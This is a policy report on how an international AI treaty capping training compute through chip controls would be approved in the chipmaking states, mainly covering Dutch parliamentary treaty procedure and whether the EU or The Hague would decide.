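# Ratifying an AI treaty in the chipmaking states: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

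## What would an AI treaty ask of the chipmaking states?

In this report, an AI treaty is an agreement between states to limit how powerful an AI system anyone may build. Most proposals set the limit in computing power, because developers train the largest systems on thousands of specialised chips, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge software. Only a few places make these chips or the machines and materials used to produce them. The most important outside the United States are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which this report calls the chipmaking states. A treaty that works through chips would need their cooperation, and their governments would normally need a parliament's approval before they could commit to it.

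No treaty of this kind exists and, as far as press coverage to mid-November 2026 shows, no governments are negotiating one. Predictions of how the four states would respond therefore have to be based on researchers' drafts, constitutional rules and how the same parliaments handled other treaties.

### From negotiation to entry into force

Government delegates negotiate and adopt a treaty's text, and ministers or ambassadors then sign it. For most politically important treaties, signing does not yet bind the state. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory only has to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and that duty ends once the state makes clear that it will not join.

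The government next seeks parliamentary approval, the domestic vote or procedure that allows it to go further. Some states also need implementing legislation, the domestic law required to carry out the treaty. Ratification, which newspapers often confuse with the parliamentary vote, comes after that. The state usually ratifies by depositing a signed document (the instrument of ratification) with the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's records. A government can have its parliament's approval for years without ever ratifying.

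Even then the treaty may bind nobody, because it binds its parties only once it enters into force. The text normally sets the condition for that, such as a certain number of ratifications or ratification by particular states, known here as required states. A single required state can hold up all the rest. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has 44 required states, and thirty years on it is not in force because the ratifications of nine are missing. If a treaty sets no condition, Article 24 of the Vienna Convention says it enters into force once every state that negotiated it has consented to be bound. States that don't want to wait can agree on provisional application, which means applying all or part of a treaty before it enters into force.

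### What the four states supply

The computation in a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak speed, the share of that speed the developer achieves, and the duration. Of these, the number of chips is the easiest for an outsider to check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) works through the figures for Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. The draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt work on AI far more capable than humans. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would need about a week to perform 10^22 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of training), the level at which the draft's monitoring of training begins. They would need two years to reach 10^24,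 the level above which the draft prohibits training. A hundred thousand H100s would reach it in under three hours. A treaty body that has lost track of a large stock of chips therefore cannot know whether anyone is keeping to the limit.

| State | What it supplies | Leading firms | What a treaty could control there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography: machines that print chip patterns with deep (DUV) or extreme (EUV) ultraviolet light; EUV prints the finest | ASML | Where new advanced chip factories can open |
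| Japan | Machines that coat and etch silicon wafers, and the chemicals for them | Tokyo Electron, JSR | The same, at other steps of production |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory: stacked memory chips that sit beside the AI processor | SK hynix, Samsung | How much memory goes into AI chips |
| Taiwan | Fabrication of the processors themselves | TSMC | How many AI processors leave the factory |

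According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips for AI hardware, ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. Japan's position is more mixed, because Tokyo Electron has American rivals in etching but almost none in the coating machines used alongside EUV scanners.

How much this concentration helps a treaty depends on which states join. Scher and colleagues concede that China has an emerging supply chain of its own, which already produces notable AI chips. Control over new production also does not cover the chips already in data centres, so their draft has a separate article on finding those.

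### The chip duties in three proposals

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) is the oldest text and imposes the lightest duties. It is a complete draft treaty that would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. States would report the amount and location of "large concentrations of advanced hardware" and accept verification at the declared sites. These duties fall on whoever holds chips. The articles do not regulate chipmaking, though a line in the preamble supports efforts to safeguard production and trade. The Netherlands would have to declare its data centres, but ASML could carry on as before.

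Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, moves the duty to the exporter. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, models his "Secure Chips Agreement" on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may not export nuclear material to states outside international safeguards. Participating states would likewise refuse to sell large quantities of the best AI chips to any country that a new international AI agency had not found compliant with its safety rules. He would phase this in, starting with a registry that gives each top-end chip its own identity, then adding a paper trail of custody with random audits, then security features on the chips themselves, and finally the refusal to supply. He thinks reports from as few as six companies would be enough to start the registry. TSMC is the only one of the six from a chipmaking state.

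The MIRI draft would impose by far the heaviest duties. Under Article VI, a technical body would monitor chip production, from the fabrication of memory and processors to the installation of finished chips in declared data centres. A factory that the body could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The draft's governing council, which would at first consist of only the United States and China, could also cap the number of AI chips made worldwide each year.

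Of the treaty's rules, the one on chipmaking equipment would restrict Dutch and Japanese exporters most. Parties could sell finished AI chips to one another with a presumption of approval, but every sale of chipmaking equipment, even between parties or inside one country, would need the consensus of the council. The definition of equipment covers lithography, deposition, etching and testing tools. An ASML machine bound for a Samsung plant in Korea could ship only if the United States and China both agreed. Scher and colleagues treat equipment more strictly because an AI chip is useful for a few years, whereas a factory keeps producing chips, and a state might join the treaty, build up an industry and then leave.

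They also require a state that withdraws to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, to remove its large chip clusters and "ASI-enabling assets" from its territory or make them permanently inoperable. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, and the draft's example of such an asset is advanced chipmaking equipment.) For South Korea, that could mean dismantling much of its most valuable export industry. Miotti's draft requires only six months' notice and a statement of reasons. Parliaments in the chipmaking states are very unlikely to overlook that difference.

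A parliament would also not know exactly what it was approving, because amendments to the MIRI draft take effect once the council's members agree, and other parties may only recommend changes. Under an earlier design, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online as a companion to a book on superintelligence, an amendment fails if any party rejects it. That design's council has fifteen seats, with permanent seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones. Neither draft reserves a seat for a chipmaking state, though Scher and colleagues expect that states with "specific leverage over AI development" might join the council later.

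### What the drafts provide on entry into force

Only Miotti sets a condition for entry into force. His treaty would take effect 60 days after any two states had ratified it, even if neither had a chip factory. He names no chipmaking state.

The MIRI draft and its companion version both end with withdrawal and set no condition for entry into force, even though other articles in the MIRI draft depend on that date. Parties have 120 days from entry into force, for example, to gather their large chip clusters into declared facilities. The binding articles on governance and chip production name the United States and China but none of the four chipmaking states. Taiwan appears in the commentary, where Scher and colleagues suggest that it could adhere without signing. If a finished treaty also lacked a condition for entry into force, the default in the Vienna Convention would apply, and the treaty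 would need the consent of every state that negotiated it. Inviting the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to negotiate would then give each of them the power to block the treaty, probably unintentionally.

Belfield outlines a concept but drafts no treaty language, so his proposal has no final clauses. He writes that the companies that matter are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and that the agreement needs the active participation of only that small group. This is closer to a list of required states than anything in either draft, but Belfield is describing who would have to take part for the scheme to work. He doesn't propose a rule delaying the treaty until all of them join.

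No draft treaty, then, requires every chipmaking state to ratify. That requirement is inferred from the supply chain. The inference is reasonable, because a production cap without Taiwan would limit very little of the world's chip production, and a ban on selling chipmaking machines to outsiders would be weak if it didn't cover ASML. But a drafter could also reasonably start with the states that are ready and press the rest to follow. Scher and colleagues lean towards this approach. They think a coalition led by the United States and China would attract nearly all other states, with economic sanctions for the reluctant. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a paper on how such agreements might end, assumes for simplicity that the NATO members and China sign. That includes the Netherlands but not Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, although Finke too expects signatories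 to put pressure on all other states.

### What governments have agreed to so far

The chipmaking states have already made much weaker commitments about chips. Japan and South Korea signed Pax Silica, a US-led declaration on securing the supply chains for minerals, semiconductors and AI infrastructure, in December 2025, and the Netherlands joined in June 2026. The declaration is not legally binding and needs no ratification, so governments could sign it without a vote in parliament. Their signatures are decent evidence that these governments will align with the United States on chip supply, which is also the motive Belfield counts on. But we can infer little from them about how their parliaments would vote on a binding treaty, especially one that gave China a say over their exports.

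Diplomacy on AI safety picked up in the autumn of 2026 without producing a binding text. According to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, the September summit between Presidents Trump and Xi set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue whose next exchange was due by November. Days earlier 22 political leaders had called for common standards and for the UN to consider a body that could verify compliance; neither the United States nor China signed. By the end of October more than 30 leaders had endorsed the call, as PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports, and its supporters were looking to a summit in Geneva in June 2027. The American position is the larger obstacle. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* recounts how the US president's science adviser rejected any centralised international control of AI at the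 UN Security Council, and describes the existing international principles and declarations as "vocabulary without obligation". (The Council of Europe has a binding convention on AI, but it sets no limit on computing power.)

Governments have not begun negotiating an AI treaty, but arguments for doing so continue to appear. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an essay published in Persuasion in June 2026, calls on governments to ban superintelligence outright. In November, Martin and Kelly (2026) argued in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on the most advanced systems can be verified and independently audited.

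### Two-level games and veto players

If negotiations did begin, each negotiator would face what the political scientist Robert Putnam called a "two-level game" in 1988. The negotiator has to bargain with foreign governments and also win a domestic majority for the resulting deal. Putnam called the set of all possible deals that could win such a majority the "win-set". A treaty is possible only if the win-sets of all the states it needs overlap. Parliaments usually vote yes or no on a finished text, since any change would reopen the negotiations with other governments.

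A small win-set can strengthen a government's bargaining position. A Dutch minister who can truthfully tell the other side that parliament will never accept a Chinese veto over ASML may well get the clause removed. But if the win-sets are too small, they don't overlap, and no agreement can be ratified. Governments also misjudge their parliaments, sign in good faith and then cannot deliver. Putnam called this involuntary defection, to distinguish it from deliberate cheating.

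Under Putnam's model, a treaty whose terms two great powers settle before bringing in everyone else could fail at ratification. Sanctions and promises might well persuade a cabinet in The Hague or Seoul to sign. But members of parliament answer to other people, and while the text was still open, nobody would have considered which terms they would ratify.

A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change policy, while a veto point is a stage in a procedure where someone can block approval. A treaty that must pass two chambers faces two veto points, but only one veto player if the same disciplined party holds a majority in both. George Tsebelis, who built a general theory of politics on veto players, argued that change becomes harder as their number grows and as their preferences move apart. Chip companies such as ASML and Samsung are not veto players because no constitution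 gives them a vote on treaties, so their influence depends on whether they can persuade someone who has one.

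## How does the Dutch parliament approve a treaty?

The Dutch parliament, the States General, consists of a 150-member lower house (Tweede Kamer) and a 75-member Senate (Eerste Kamer). Under Article 91 of the Constitution, no treaty can bind the Kingdom of the Netherlands without parliament's prior approval. The government also needs parliament's approval to leave a treaty, so if the Netherlands joined the MIRI treaty, it could give the twelve months' notice of withdrawal only after parliament had agreed. The Kingdom Act on the Approval and Publication of Treaties of 1994 sets out the detailed rules. The *Compilation of Constitutional and Legislative Provisions on Treaty Practice of the Netherlands*, by the research institutes BIICL in London and CIL in Singapore, includes the constitutional provisions and the Act in English.

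### From the cabinet to the two chambers

Members of parliament can usually follow a treaty before it is signed, because the foreign minister regularly sends them a list of negotiations in progress. *Verdragen in voorbereiding* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2026), the April 2026 edition of that list, marks the drafts that count as politically important. The government may leave a negotiation off the list if its existence has to stay secret.

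Once the negotiators have agreed on a text, the foreign ministry takes it to the cabinet. The cabinet normally decides at the same time whether to sign, which approval procedure to use, whether to apply the treaty provisionally and whether it needs implementing legislation, according to *Evaluatie van de Rijkswet van 21 april 2017* (Morijn and van Vugt, 2024), an evaluation of a change to the Kingdom Act. After signature, the government asks the Council of State, its main adviser on legislation, for an opinion. The opinion does not bind the government, but parliament receives it with the government's written reply.

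Parliament can then approve the treaty in one of two ways. Tacit approval requires no vote. The government submits the treaty to both chambers, and it counts as approved unless someone entitled to do so asks for an approval bill within 30 days. One-fifth of either chamber can ask, which means 30 members of the lower house or 15 senators, according to Eerste Kamer's *Overzicht van ter stilzwijgende goedkeuring voorgelegde verdragen* (2026). Ministers cannot use the summer recess to get a treaty approved unnoticed, because two-thirds of the 30 days must fall outside a recess, according to KCBR's *Termijn van dertig dagen*, a page of the official handbook on drafting legislation.

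Express approval takes an act of parliament, which both chambers must pass. Neither chamber can amend the treaty itself, so a majority that wants different terms has to reject the bill and send the government back to renegotiate. The lower house can, however, amend the approval bill. Morijn and van Vugt give the example of adding reservations, which exclude or change the effect of a treaty provision for the state making them, as far as international law allows. This would probably not help ASML much. The Vienna Convention rules out reservations that are incompatible with a treaty's object and purpose, and a general exemption for Dutch lithography machines would be hard to defend on that test.

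### The Caribbean countries

The Kingdom consists of four countries: the Netherlands, Aruba, Curaçao and Sint Maarten. Only the Kingdom can conclude treaties, but it can ratify them for one or more of its parts. If a treaty affects the Caribbean countries, the government must consult them while preparing it and submit it to their parliaments at the same time as to the States General. Each Caribbean country's representative in The Hague, the Minister Plenipotentiary, can also demand express approval of a treaty that concerns that country.

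None of the three Caribbean governments can stop the Netherlands from joining a treaty, but each can keep its own country out of an economic or financial treaty by declaring, with reasons, that the treaty would harm it. An AI treaty with export duties could well count as economic. Curaçao might then stay out, and a developer could seek a site there for a data centre that the treaty would not allow in Amsterdam. To prevent this, drafters would have to insist on ratification for the whole Kingdom. That could take longer, although the Kingdom can, if necessary, make the implementing rules itself when one of the countries has failed to introduce them.

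### Treaties that parliament does not have to approve

Article 7 of the Kingdom Act exempts six kinds of treaty. Parliament need not approve a treaty that:

- an act of parliament has exempted;
- only implements a treaty it has already approved;
- lasts no more than a year and creates no substantial financial obligations for the Kingdom;
- has to remain secret for compelling reasons;
- extends a treaty that is about to expire;
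- only amends an annex that implements an approved treaty.

A treaty that conflicts with the Constitution always needs parliamentary approval. For implementing treaties and extensions, the government must notify parliament first, and one-fifth of the members of either chamber then has 30 days to demand the approval procedure.

About half of the treaties that the Kingdom concluded between 2012 and 2022 fell under one of these exemptions, based on the counts in Morijn and van Vugt. Three of the exemptions could matter for AI.

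A one-year agreement to refuse certain export licences might need no approval, because ASML rather than the state would bear the losses. This is an inference from the wording of the Act, and it holds only if ministers can already refuse the licences under existing law. The agreement would also be a stopgap, because 30 members of the lower house could demand approval if the government proposed to extend it.

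The exemption for implementing treaties could cover the practical arrangements for inspecting particular sites, if the parent treaty left those to a later agreement between the Netherlands and the inspecting body.

Parliament would have most reason to worry about the exemption for annexes. An AI treaty would probably put its technical thresholds in an annex so that governments could adjust them as chips improve. The government could then accept a lower threshold without returning to parliament, unless the act approving the treaty says otherwise. The lower house could therefore amend the approval bill to require parliament's approval for each change. That would give members some control over what they were agreeing to, but it would clash with the council's power under the MIRI draft to amend the treaty.

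### What the approval figures show

Morijn and van Vugt compared two periods of five and a half years, one before and one after a change in the law that required the government to tell parliament which treaty provisions people could invoke directly in court.

| | January 2012 to June 2017 | July 2017 to December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties submitted for approval | 279 | 169 |
| Approved tacitly | 214 | 131 |
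| Submitted for tacit approval, then moved to the express route on demand | 7 | 3 |
| Submitted for express approval from the start | 58 | 35 |
| Refused by either chamber | 0 | 0 |
| Average time for approval | 201 days | 195 days |

Neither chamber refused any of the 448 treaties. Of the 103 that took the express route, 98 had become law when Morijn and van Vugt finished their work. Two bills were still pending, and the government had withdrawn three, including one for a tax treaty with Kenya, where ratification had stalled on the Kenyan side. The totals include a few proposals to leave a treaty.

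Outright refusal looks very unlikely on this record, but few of these treaties resemble one that would restrict the country's most valuable technology company. The three treaties for which members demanded a bill in the second period concerned an international centre for migration policy, double taxation with Cyprus and the legal status of American military personnel in Curaçao. In each case, a few parties in the lower house asked a modest number of questions, hardly anyone attended the debate, and the Senate passed the bill without discussion. The 35 include exceptions such as CETA, the EU's disputed trade agreement with Canada. The figures also leave out any treaty that a government dropped before submission because it expected to lose.

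Delay is the more realistic risk. The average of about 200 days covers both routes, and the tacit one is usually shorter, so a treaty that needs an act of parliament will probably take longer. When members demanded a bill after the government had chosen the tacit route, the time from submission to an approval act averaged 462 days in the first period and 820 in the second. The second average covers only three treaties, and the fall of the cabinet in 2021 inflated it.

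### An AI treaty with export duties and inspections

If the Netherlands signed a treaty with a few of the duties from the existing proposals, it would have to block sales of chipmaking machines to states outside the treaty, make companies report large clusters of AI chips, and let international inspectors into data centres and ASML's factories.

The government could not sensibly seek tacit approval for such a treaty. Its contribution to the Council of Europe's *Treaties not requiring parliamentary approval* (2026), dated 1 September 2026, lists three situations in which it does not use that procedure: the treaty could conflict with the Constitution, the treaty requires implementing legislation, or the government expects parliament to want a discussion. The treaty in this example would need legislation to oblige companies to report their chips and to give inspectors from a new international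 body the right to enter private premises. Parliament would certainly want to discuss it too.

That rules out approval in 30 days. The treaty would go to the Council of State, then to the lower house and then to the Senate, along with any changes to Dutch law it required. Going by past averages, six or seven months would be quick and more than a year would not be surprising. If the treaty made the Netherlands a required state, every other party would have to wait for Dutch approval.

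After parliament approves a treaty, the cabinet still decides whether to ratify it. The Act expressly allows the government to decide against ratification, and it then only has to inform parliament at once. A cabinet that had signed under American pressure could obtain its approval act and then delay ratification until, say, South Korea had ratified.

### Starting before parliament has approved

The main way to start applying a treaty sooner is provisional application, which section 15 of the Kingdom Act allows if the interests of the Kingdom require it. The government may not provisionally apply a treaty that conflicts with the Constitution. If a treaty is awaiting approval, the government also may not provisionally apply any provision that conflicts with an act of parliament.

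The government's reply to the Council of Europe gives a stricter test, requiring "exceptional circumstances of a compelling nature". That phrase appears in section 10, which deals with a different kind of emergency, and not in section 15. The government may have used it by mistake, or to describe how cautiously ministers use the power. In its 2016 account to the United Nations, the government said instead that the Kingdom's interest in starting early must outweigh parliament's interest in approving first. The Council of State expects a specific justification and prompt notice to parliament, and it has criticised a delay of almost two months between signature and notification.

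The government would have to consider each duty in the AI treaty separately. If existing law already lets a minister refuse an export licence for the reasons in the treaty, the government could start refusing licences soon after signature, assuming that the Netherlands rather than the EU has the power to decide. Reporting and inspection are harder. If Dutch law has no provision on foreign inspectors, it does not conflict with the treaty, so the government could invite companies to admit inspectors but could not force them to. If a statute required officials to keep a company's trade secrets confidential, they could not carry out a treaty duty to share those secrets until parliament changed the statute.

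Treaty provisions that bind companies or citizens directly can take effect only after publication. By default, publication used to count from the first day of the second month after the text appeared. The Tweede Kamer's *Wijziging van de Rijkswet goedkeuring en bekendmaking verdragen* (2026), a bill that became law in April 2026, moves this to the day after the text appears. It leaves the approval procedure unchanged.

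Section 10 goes further than provisional application by letting the government, in exceptional and compelling circumstances, bind the Kingdom fully before it submits the treaty to parliament. The government must join with the reservation that the Kingdom will terminate the treaty if parliament refuses approval, and it must seek that approval as soon as possible. The section could suit an AI emergency, but the other parties would have to accept a member that might leave within months, which the MIRI draft's withdrawal rules are meant to prevent.

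### Would inspections trigger the two-thirds rule?

Under Article 91(3), a treaty that conflicts with the Constitution needs two-thirds of the votes cast in each chamber. With every member present, the threshold would rise from 76 to 100 votes in the lower house and from 38 to 50 in the Senate. De Graaf (2004), writing for the cabinet in *Kabinetsstandpunt art. 91, derde lid, van de Grondwet*, defended the higher threshold, arguing that such a treaty in substance amends the Constitution. Approving the treaty is still easier than making a normal amendment, which has to pass both chambers twice, with a lower-house election in between.

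Parliament has rarely used the procedure. Besselink's study for the interior ministry, *De constitutionele bepalingen over verdragen die van de Grondwet afwijken*, lists four cases in the rule's first fifty years. They concerned the European Defence Community in 1954, the transfer of New Guinea to Indonesia in 1962, the Statute of the International Criminal Court in 2001 and, in the Senate only, the 1998 treaty that allowed a Scottish court to try the Lockerbie suspects on Dutch soil.

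An AI treaty would raise the question of whether the two-thirds rule applies, because it gives an international body powers over Dutch companies. Article 92 of the Constitution allows treaties to confer legislative, executive and judicial powers on international institutions, subject "where necessary" to that rule. De Graaf set out the cabinet's view that a transfer of powers requires a two-thirds majority only if it departs from a specific constitutional provision. On this view, it is not enough that the transfer conflicts with the spirit of the Constitution or that the powers are substantial. Besselink's study had recommended a broader test, which the cabinet rejected as too vague.

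On this reading, inspections alone would probably not trigger the rule. Letting foreign officials exercise authority in an ASML factory may conflict with the idea that only the Dutch state does so on Dutch territory. But in its opinion on the International Criminal Court, printed by the Tweede Kamer (2000), the Council of State considered the principle of territoriality too vague to serve as a test until legal rules had made it concrete. The Constitution restricts entry into homes but has no similar article on factories and data centres. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Netherlands ratified in 1995, is a useful precedent. It allows international inspectors into private chemical plants, and it is not among Besselink's four cases.

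Other parts of the MIRI draft are more likely to conflict with the Constitution. A company like ASML would want to challenge the council's veto over its sales in court. Article 17 of the Constitution protects access to the courts and, since 2022, has guaranteed a fair trial before an independent court. In the Lockerbie case the government argued that the court need not be Dutch. That argument could support an AI treaty with its own tribunal, but not one that gave companies no access to any court. The duty to dismantle chipmaking equipment on withdrawal is probably easier to reconcile with the Constitution, because Article 14 lets parliament regulate when owners receive compensation for property that the authorities destroy.

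The narrow reading could also change. In an Eerste Kamer debate during the 2018–2019 session, a speaker said that two state commissions had favoured a wider interpretation of Article 91(3). If a future cabinet adopted a wider interpretation, a treaty giving the United States and China a veto over Dutch exports would be an obvious candidate for the two-thirds vote.

Parliament decides by ordinary majority whether a treaty conflicts with the Constitution. The lower house can amend the approval bill to add or remove the clause requiring a two-thirds majority. The 51 members who could defeat a treaty under that clause therefore cannot impose it on their own. They would first have to persuade some of the treaty's supporters that the Constitution required it, and a critical opinion from the Council of State would help. The Senate's position is less settled. According to de Graaf, it must vote on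 the bill as the lower house sends it, with or without the clause. In the Lockerbie case, however, the senators decided for themselves that a two-thirds majority was necessary.

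## Would the decision lie with The Hague or with the European Union?

The Dutch parliament approves treaties that the Kingdom joins. If the European Union joins a treaty and the Netherlands does not, parliament has nothing to approve, although the treaty binds the Netherlands as an EU member. Morijn and van Vugt left such treaties out of their evaluation, so they are not among the 448 treaties that parliament never refused. A chip treaty joined only by the EU could therefore restrict ASML without an approval vote in The Hague.

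Whether The Hague or the EU would decide depends on what the treaty regulates. The EU can act only where its founding treaties give it the power, which lawyers call a competence. If the competence is exclusive, only the EU may legislate and conclude treaties. Member states may also act in fields of shared competence, though the more the EU legislates, the less they can do on their own. A treaty that the EU and its member states conclude together is called a mixed agreement, and the member states also ratify it.

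No court has ruled on a treaty that limits AI by controlling chips. Judging by how the EU's Court of Justice has treated other agreements, the decision on a treaty that only restricted exports would lie with the EU. If the treaty also included inspections and limits on production inside Europe, the Dutch parliament would probably have to approve it too, as perhaps would the parliaments of the other 26 member states.

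### Why export controls are mostly an EU matter

Article 3 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) gives the EU exclusive competence over the common commercial policy, which is its trade policy. Article 207 expressly includes export policy in it. The Court of Justice held in 1995 that a restriction on exports is trade policy even if its purpose is security, and that member states may impose such restrictions themselves only where EU law authorises them to. The case concerned an industrial oven that the German company Werner wanted to sell to Libya. Germany had refused the licence on grounds of security and foreign policy.

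Most of the current rules are in the Dual-Use Regulation (Regulation 2021/821), which rests on Article 207. It lists goods with both civilian and military uses that may not leave the EU without a licence, but national authorities decide on individual licences. When Dutch officials decide whether ASML may ship a machine on that list, they are applying EU law.

Article 3(2) TFEU also gives the EU exclusive competence to conclude an agreement that "may affect common rules or alter their scope". According to the European Commission's summary of the case law in its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), this condition can be met when EU rules already largely cover the treaty's subject. The EU can thus gain exclusive competence over a treaty by legislating, without changing its founding treaties.

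The EU might claim the decision on the central rule of an AI treaty, a cap on the computing power used in training. Its AI Act of 2024 already presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and it gives the developer of such a model extra duties. But the Act regulates AI that companies put on the market or into use, and it largely exempts research before that point. The Commission could argue that a ban on large training runs would alter the scope of the Act, so the decision belongs to the EU. A government that wanted to decide for itself would answer that EU lawmakers deliberately left research out. Both arguments are reasonable, and nobody can be sure which the Court would accept.

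Some rules on chipmaking machines would also go beyond trade policy. The MIRI draft requires council consent for sales within a country as well as for exports. If ASML delivers a machine to a factory in Dresden, the delivery is not an export under the Dual-Use Regulation, and goods normally move freely between member states. Restricting that sale would fall under the internal market, where the EU and its member states share competence.

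### What national governments keep

Article 9 of the Dual-Use Regulation lets a member state require licences for goods that are not on the EU's common list, for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used this power in 2023 for some of ASML's DUV machines. It could use the power again to carry out a treaty, but being allowed to adopt a national list probably does not entitle it to conclude a binding agreement about one. The Dutch, Japanese and American governments avoided this question in 2023 because they published national rules on chip controls but never a treaty. EU lawmakers can also narrow the national power, and it matters less in practice as the common list grows. The Commission added some chipmaking equipment to that list in 2025.

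A Dutch minister would probably next cite Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. But the Court has repeatedly held that a government cannot escape EU law just by declaring that a measure protects national security. The minister's argument would be strongest if a treaty gave inspectors access to military or intelligence data centres, and much weaker for a commercial sale to Samsung.

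Article 346 TFEU allows a member state to protect its essential security interests in the production of and trade in arms, but only for military goods on a 1958 list, which does not include commercial lithography machines. The article also lets a state withhold information if disclosure would harm its essential security interests. The Netherlands might rely on this to keep details of its defence ministry's computers from a treaty body, even if the EU had agreed that member states would report their chips.

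### What makes an agreement mixed

In 2015 the Commission asked the Court of Justice whether the EU could conclude a trade agreement with Singapore on its own. In Opinion 2/15, issued in May 2017, the Court found the EU exclusively competent for nearly everything in the agreement, including goods, services, intellectual property and foreign direct investment. Even the commitments on labour and the environment counted as trade policy, because they set conditions for trade between the parties.

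Two subjects fell outside exclusive competence: portfolio investment, which means buying shares without seeking control of the company, and a procedure that let investors sue governments before a special tribunal. The Court held that the procedure required the member states' consent because it would remove such claims from the jurisdiction of their courts. Supporting provisions, such as duties to exchange information, fell under the same competence as the substantive clauses they served.

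By this reasoning, an AI treaty's duty to report exports of machines would remain within the EU's competence, because the duty supports the export controls. A tribunal for companies might solve the problem of access to a court under the Dutch Constitution, but it could also make the treaty mixed if it replaced the Dutch courts.

The EU and Singapore split their agreement after the opinion. The EU concluded the trade part alone, and it entered into force in November 2019. The investment part needed ratification by every member state, which was still incomplete five years later. Drafters of an AI treaty could similarly put export obligations in a first treaty and everything else in a second, but the first might then be in force for years without the inspections needed to check compliance.

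Member states must join an agreement alongside the EU, making it a mixed agreement, if any part of it falls entirely outside EU competence. If the doubtful clauses fall under shared competence, the choice is political, and the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states vote, can decide that the EU will act alone. Opinion 2/15 at first seemed to rule this out for portfolio investment. In December 2017, in a case Germany had brought over changes to a railway convention, the Court explained that in the opinion it had only noted that the Council had no majority for acting alone.

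Governments often prefer a mixed agreement, since they become parties in their own right and their parliaments keep a vote. The Commission thought the EU could conclude CETA, the trade agreement with Canada, on its own, but in 2016 it proposed a mixed agreement because the member states insisted. Dutch ministers facing angry debates about ASML would have the same incentive to insist on one. A legal analysis of an AI treaty can therefore identify when national parliaments must vote, but they may also get a vote when the law doesn't require it.

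### How the EU approves a treaty

Article 218 TFEU sets out the procedure for EU treaties. The Council authorises negotiations, which the Commission normally conducts. The Council later decides whether to sign the treaty and whether to conclude it, which is the EU's equivalent of ratification. For trade agreements and most others that matter here, the European Parliament must consent before the Council concludes them. Parliament can accept or reject the text but cannot amend it.

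The Council usually decides by qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The Netherlands could not block a treaty alone and would have to comply once the EU had concluded it. The other governments would probably still try hard to avoid outvoting the country where ASML is based. The Dutch parliament could question its minister and adopt motions on how to vote in the Council, but it could no longer block the treaty.

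The choice of legal basis can change how the EU approves an AI treaty. If the Council treated the treaty as foreign and security policy rather than trade, it would normally have to decide unanimously, so any one government could block the treaty. If the treaty related exclusively to that policy, the Council would not need the European Parliament's consent. Supporters would therefore want a text that regulates trade in chips and machines, because describing the same rules as arms control could replace the majority vote with a unanimity requirement.

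Members of the European Parliament seem open to a treaty. In November 2026 they voted 405 to 133 for a resolution calling for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with the EU in a leading role, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. But the resolution was mostly about AI in European politics and administration, and its call for an agreement covered technologies with global security implications in general. The result is weak evidence of how they would vote on limiting ASML's sales.

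Before the EU concludes an agreement, any member state, the European Parliament, the Council or the Commission can ask the Court of Justice whether the agreement is compatible with the founding treaties, including whether the EU has the power to conclude it alone. If the Court says no, the agreement cannot enter into force for the EU unless the parties amend it or the member states change the founding treaties. The Court took almost two years to deliver Opinion 2/15. An opponent of the AI treaty could request an opinion to gain time, while a supporter might want one early to avoid a later challenge.

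### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The only binding international treaty on AI so far has been through this procedure. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not regulate chips, and it excludes national defence.

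EU procedure affected the talks from the start. Drawing partly on interviews with people involved, Hoxtell of the Global Public Policy Institute reports in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025) that Commission officials deliberately slowed the negotiations in 2022 until member states gave them a mandate that November. Serious negotiations began only in the spring of 2023, and the Commission and the United States then dominated them. Dutch diplomats would be in a similar position if a chip treaty fell under exclusive EU competence. They could influence the Commission's instructions, but they would have trouble winning concessions from Washington or Beijing by pointing to opposition in their own parliament.

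The Commission proposed on 3 June 2025 that the EU conclude the convention. The European Parliament consented on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Council of the EU adopted its decision on 21 April, and the EU ratified on 15 May, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. Even without the national parliaments, the process took over eleven months from proposal to ratification, longer than the Dutch parliament takes on average to approve a treaty.

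The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) bases the EU's conclusion of the convention on Article 114 TFEU, the internal market article that also underlies most of the AI Act. Because the convention and the Act largely overlap, the Council found that concluding the convention could affect common EU rules. The EU therefore had exclusive competence under Article 3(2) TFEU, and only the EU should become a party.

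The decision is a limited precedent for a treaty on chips. The Council notes that the convention excludes national security, and it instructs the Commission to take no position on it in meetings of the parties. It also wants a fresh assessment of competence for each future AI agreement. A treaty on lithography machines would overlap with the Dual-Use Regulation far more than with the AI Act. The EU might still have exclusive competence over it, but for different reasons.

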